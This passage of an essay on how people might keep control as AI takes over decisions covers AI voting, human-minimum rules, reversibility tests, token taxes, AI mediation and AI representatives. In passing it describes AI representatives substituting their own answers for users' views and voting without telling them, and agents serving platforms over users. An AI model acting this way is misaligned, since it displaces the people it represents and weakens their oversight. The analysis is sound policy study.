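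Dai's argument concerns responsibility, so it doesn't rule out a system that can suffer without being responsible for anything. Nobody currently has a reliable test for whether a system can suffer. In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) warns that without such a test, people may do a terrible wrong to an enormous number of beings by denying rights to systems that deserve them, or may needlessly sacrifice real people's interests by granting full rights to systems that feel nothing. Granting the vote by mistake would be especially risky, because if the machines came to outnumber people, people could no longer vote to take it back, whereas protection against cruelty would be much easier to withdraw.

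Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss how the ease of copying software would complicate voting, even if everyone agreed that a system deserved a vote. A child takes eighteen years to become a voter and may not vote as the parents want. If each copy of a model had a vote, a company in a town of 20,000 voters could train a model to hold the views it wanted, run 20,001 copies before polling day, and win every election.

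If the town allowed one vote per model instead of one per copy, it would need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new voter. If it does, the company could gain votes by releasing more versions. If it doesn't, the company could still change how the model votes by updating it.

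## What could keep people in charge?

People who count as "we" still need a way to influence decisions. Some proposals would keep people directly involved in making them. Others would protect people's income and bargaining power, or use AI to help large groups work out what they want.

### A minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, at least in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The right minimum would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. Such a rule would address people's loss of seats and votes.

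How much control people keep depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Suppose AI systems hold three of the five seats on the housing association's repairs committee, and a new rule says that a motion needs three votes, including at least one person's. The AI systems can no longer pass a motion alone, but neither can the two people. The people can block a motion only if they both refuse, because either of them can side with the AI systems against the other. To let people pass motions as well as block them, the rule would have to guarantee that they can win a vote without the AI systems' support.

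People can also satisfy either version in name only. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that human authority is real only if people's choices shape the outcome. For example, a doctor who disputes an AI system's diagnosis must be able to change it, and her change must take effect. But a doctor who never disputes anything would also pass this test, and legal requirements for human review have the same weakness.

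Agency audits, which RAND is still developing, might show what the people present contribute to a decision. Moon and Boudreaux want benchmarks that detect when a system removes people from decisive coalitions or shapes which options reach them. HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), tests how assistants treat individual users, so it can't detect either problem. Testing a model in isolation would also miss them, because one council may use the model to summarise files while another uses it to draft decisions. Auditors would have to visit institutions regularly, as accountants do.

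Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can still understand it. But they don't yet know how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and both could raise these figures.

### Could one office go back?

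Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To restore it, they would need to have kept human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate. The following example, with invented figures, shows what a test might involve in the town's planning office.

The office receives 20 applications a week. Before the office had the software, each application took an officer six hours. Officers had 30 hours a week for casework, so the office employed four. It now has two, one of whom has only ever worked with the software. For four weeks, the officers and the committee work by hand. The software still drafts decisions, but a clerk keeps the drafts sealed so the office can later compare them with its own decisions and clear the backlog quickly when the test ends.

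| | What the test finds | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The experienced officer takes 6 hours per application and the newer one 12, so they finish 7.5 of the 20 each week | Two and a half more experienced officers |
| Records | The officers can find the reasons for only four of ten past refusals, because the rest are in the supplier's system | A contract that makes the supplier hand over records as ordinary files |
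| Committee | Members decide eight cases without a draft, and a lawyer thinks three of the decisions would fail on appeal | Regular practice in writing reasons |
| Time | The backlog is 50 applications after four weeks, and would be 325 if hiring took six months | A list of retired officers willing to return at short notice |
| Cost | The extra officers would cost £112,500 a year, at £45,000 each, minus any savings on software | Money in reserve |

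This council could return to deciding applications by hand, but not quickly. Keeping people in practice would be cheaper. Deciding two of the 20 applications by hand each week would take 12 hours at the old pace, or about £18,000 of officers' time a year. The newer officer would learn the job, and the council could regularly compare its officers' judgement with the software's.

A good result could still mislead. Staff who know the date of the test can prepare for it, and an office that passes this year may fail next year because one person has retired. The test also can't show whether councillors would ever choose to go back.

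It makes sense to test early, because a skill may be easier to keep than to regain. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how human capability changes as people delegate. They assume that people need practice and some existing capability to learn, and forget what they don't use. Their model predicts a threshold beyond which dependence on AI becomes irreversible. They calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, but did not observe the threshold itself.

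One office can't preserve its expertise alone, either. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both knowledge of the particular case and general knowledge that a community shares. People add to the shared knowledge when they learn for themselves, and good AI advice gives them less reason to. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people in the model better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its result depends on the assumption that only human effort sustains general knowledge. If that assumption is right, the planning office could keep passing its annual test until the country stopped training planners.

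### Taxes, ownership and income

Governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on work, which would shrink if AI did most of it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε is an elasticity that governs how much labour there is to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when workers earn 60% of all income, but under 10% when they earn a tenth of it.

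Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. AI companies often charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the tax would add a percentage, such as 10%, to that charge. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the money, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

To stop AI companies under-reporting their tokens, the cloud companies that run the models would first try to verify the count from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two steps. A company could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers.

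The tax would do little for workers' bargaining power, because Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumption and exempt AI that businesses buy as an input. An insurance company that replaced its claims handlers with AI would seem to pay no tax on it. The exemption makes economic sense, since taxing inputs discourages investment, but it means the tax would raise revenue without making it more expensive to replace people.

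Irwin and colleagues fear that once AI provides most government revenue, governments will neglect their citizens, as some oil states do, and they want the token tax in place before then. But the tax would itself make governments depend on AI revenue. They also claim most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia. Many Saudis live comfortably but have almost no say in who governs them. A token tax that worked perfectly could leave people in other countries in the same position.

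A guaranteed income has a similar limit. It could prevent absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment, because receiving a payment doesn't give people influence over its size, its conditions, or what the rest of the economy produces. In 2016 Alaska's governor roughly halved the dividend the state pays residents from its oil fund, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans used their votes to elect a governor who had promised larger payments, a power that the dividend alone would not have given them.

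A secure income helps people use what influence they have. Someone who isn't worried about the rent can spend an evening at a planning meeting or turn down a bad job. But refusing the job puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need them.

Shared ownership could give people more influence if it came with votes. Irwin and colleagues mention public investment funds and AI run as a public utility as possible additions to the tax. Suppose a national fund owned 30% of the company that supplies the town's planning software. If the finance minister cast the fund's votes, the minister would have the influence and residents would only get dividends. If residents elected the fund's trustees, they would have some say over the company, though only if the trustees understood what it was doing.

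### Can AI help people decide together?

Votes are more useful to people who can work out what they jointly want. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
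2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The people rank those drafts and criticise the winner.
5. The machine revises the statement in the same way, and the people vote again.

The process takes about 15 minutes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all UK residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' statements. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The findings also held in a demographically representative sample.

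A 56% preference is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. Tessler and colleagues care more about speed and scale than about beating human mediators. Someone who can mediate between five people could hardly combine a thousand opinions.

The participants never spoke to each other, as people usually do when they deliberate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection by Volpe, who argues that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus isn't the goal of discussion. The machine also has some control over the agenda, because people can only rank the statements it shows them. Their criticisms limit this control, but people won't object to the absence of an option they have never thought of. If the second model is worse at predicting the views of people who write in non-standard English, those people lose some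 influence before anyone votes. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

To include 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues imagine seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. People could check the result at every level, but merging statements in stages can distort it. If each stage followed the majority, a view could win with only 216 supporters, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating would make this extremely unlikely, so nobody with a stake in the result should assign the seats.

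AI can also help people talk to each other directly. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) describes a study in which a language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and those who accepted them found the conversation better. This keeps the argument between people, although it reaches far fewer of them at once.

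Such tools address the townspeople's original problem, which was that they all wanted to save the high street but had no way to decide together. A joint statement would help them only if the council had to respond to it. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which certain groups were much less willing to accept AI mediation.

### When does a representative replace the person?

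The Habermas Machine predicts what people think and then asks them. An AI representative takes part when they are absent. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by how much the outcome changes when it takes a person's place. Roughly, they measure the largest value of

| E(Q with the person) − E(Q with the representative) |

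over a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, where E(Q) is the expected value of the result. A good representative keeps this gap small and needn't copy the person's words. They found it feasible to train language models for this role in small groups that were trying to reach consensus.

This test would be far too easy if it were applied only to a national referendum. One vote almost never changes the result, so even a representative that always voted against its owner's wishes would barely change the expected outcome. The range of procedures must therefore include some in which her vote could decide the matter.

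*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents on a public website to represent their users. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can then join debates without asking her. It writes an opinion for her and ranks possible group statements. She can correct any of this later, and a weekly email shows her something the agent did in her name.

Agents wrote more similar opinions from memory than after interviewing users on the topic. The average similarity within a debate, where 1 means identical, was 0.745 for opinions from memory and 0.649 for those from interviews, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. This suggests that language models may be substituting their own usual answers for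 what they know about the user.

Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the same uncertainty applies to officials who never override a system. Low and colleagues add that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, which is difficult if they are absent.

An AI representative that predicts a person's view has replaced her if the decision no longer depends on what she thinks now. One test is whether her vote would change if she changed her mind before the decision took effect. Even an accurate representative can fail this test. It might correctly predict what a resident thinks about the old dairy this morning, but not what she would think after an hour with the family next door to it. The neighbours would also have no reason to persuade her if the AI was going to cast her vote anyway.

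By this standard, an AI representative extends its owner's influence when it votes on minor matters and tells her in time to object. Low and colleagues rightly point out that many people would otherwise have no say in those decisions. But if it votes on something she cares about and doesn't tell her until next week's email, it has taken her place.

A person with an AI representative also needs to know whose interests it serves. Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, want personal AI agents to owe their users duties of care and loyalty, a familiar idea in the law on people who act for others. They expect resistance from businesses, which have more to gain from agents that serve the platform. Without such duties, a company that ran a million representatives could influence a million votes with a single update.

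### Collective control of how AI is built

People could also influence AI systems while developers are still building them. Bachmann and colleagues match the choices in a system's development to known problems in social choice theory. In "portioning", for example, a group divides a fixed total among several uses, as the public might when deciding what share of the training data should come from each language. In "epistemic voting", voters try to find a correct answer, like workers who disagree about how to label a picture. Many stages are too technical for most people, so advocacy groups or regulators might represent the public, but these intermediaries could then end up with the real authority.

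Bachmann and colleagues propose no specific procedure and report no trials. Tessler and colleagues describe an encouraging precedent, the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other experts argued over how to rank people on the waiting list, and their decisions became an algorithm that weighs ten factors. The process took 20 years, and it worked because a public body was willing to adopt the result. A private AI company has no obligation to adopt such a result unless a government imposes one.

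### What one organisation can do alone

Kulveit and colleagues support several of these ideas, including required human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people. They consider measures that limit AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because people have more reason to get around a limit when it sacrifices more value. They also think society needs research into how a whole civilisation of people and machines can stay aligned with human interests. In January 2025 they wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Later proposals fill in some details but still don't provide such a plan.

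A measure that costs its user more than it brings in will struggle wherever rivals can skip it. This suggests a rough division of labour:

| Measure | Who could make it work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility tests, practice by hand, portable records | A single organisation | A small regular cost with no visible benefit in most years |
| AI mediation and representatives | A single council or association | Leaders can ignore the result |
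| Minimum human participation | A public body alone, but a state where firms compete | Firms that ignore it are cheaper |
| Token taxes, public funds, guaranteed income | A state, preferably with others | Companies can move, and powerful countries can retaliate |
| Collective control of AI development | The states where developers work | People in other countries have no vote there |
| Limits on AI ownership and autonomy | An agreement among states | Countries that refuse may grow faster |

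The measures in the top row are the easiest to start with because organisations have selfish reasons to adopt them. A firm that can't manage without its AI supplier will have to accept whatever price the supplier asks when the contract ends, and the firm will stop working if the system fails. These reasons weaken as the savings from having no human staff grow, so self-interest probably won't preserve human expertise forever.

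Measures that need several states to cooperate are much harder. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues hope that a group of willing countries could resist such pressure, as the EU did when it passed its privacy and AI laws. Calls to slow AI development face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

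### Delegation that people can take back

People can do all this and still delegate work. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that meaningful agency requires people to be able to shape important aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but not to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. On this view, kidney patients gain from an algorithm that applies agreed rules, and planning officers lose nothing important if software checks whether a form is complete. They can spend the time saved visiting sites.

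Revocable delegation works best when the delegated authority ends unless people agree to renew it. The repairs committee's two AI members could keep the housing association's software contract going because it renewed automatically. If renewal required votes from four of the five members, at least two of the three people would have to agree. Any authority that an institution gives to a machine could be set to expire in the same way.

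Some decisions need more caution because their effects can't be reversed. If a council lets software approve demolitions, it can later take back that power, but the buildings already demolished will still be gone. Irreversible decisions by the software could be held until a person has examined them, while ordinary ones take effect at once.

An expiry date could become a formality if members renew the authority in a batch with other items. The council could guard against this by basing each renewal on its latest reversibility test. If the officers could no longer assess applications by hand, the council would renew the authority for only a few months and use that time to hire and train people.
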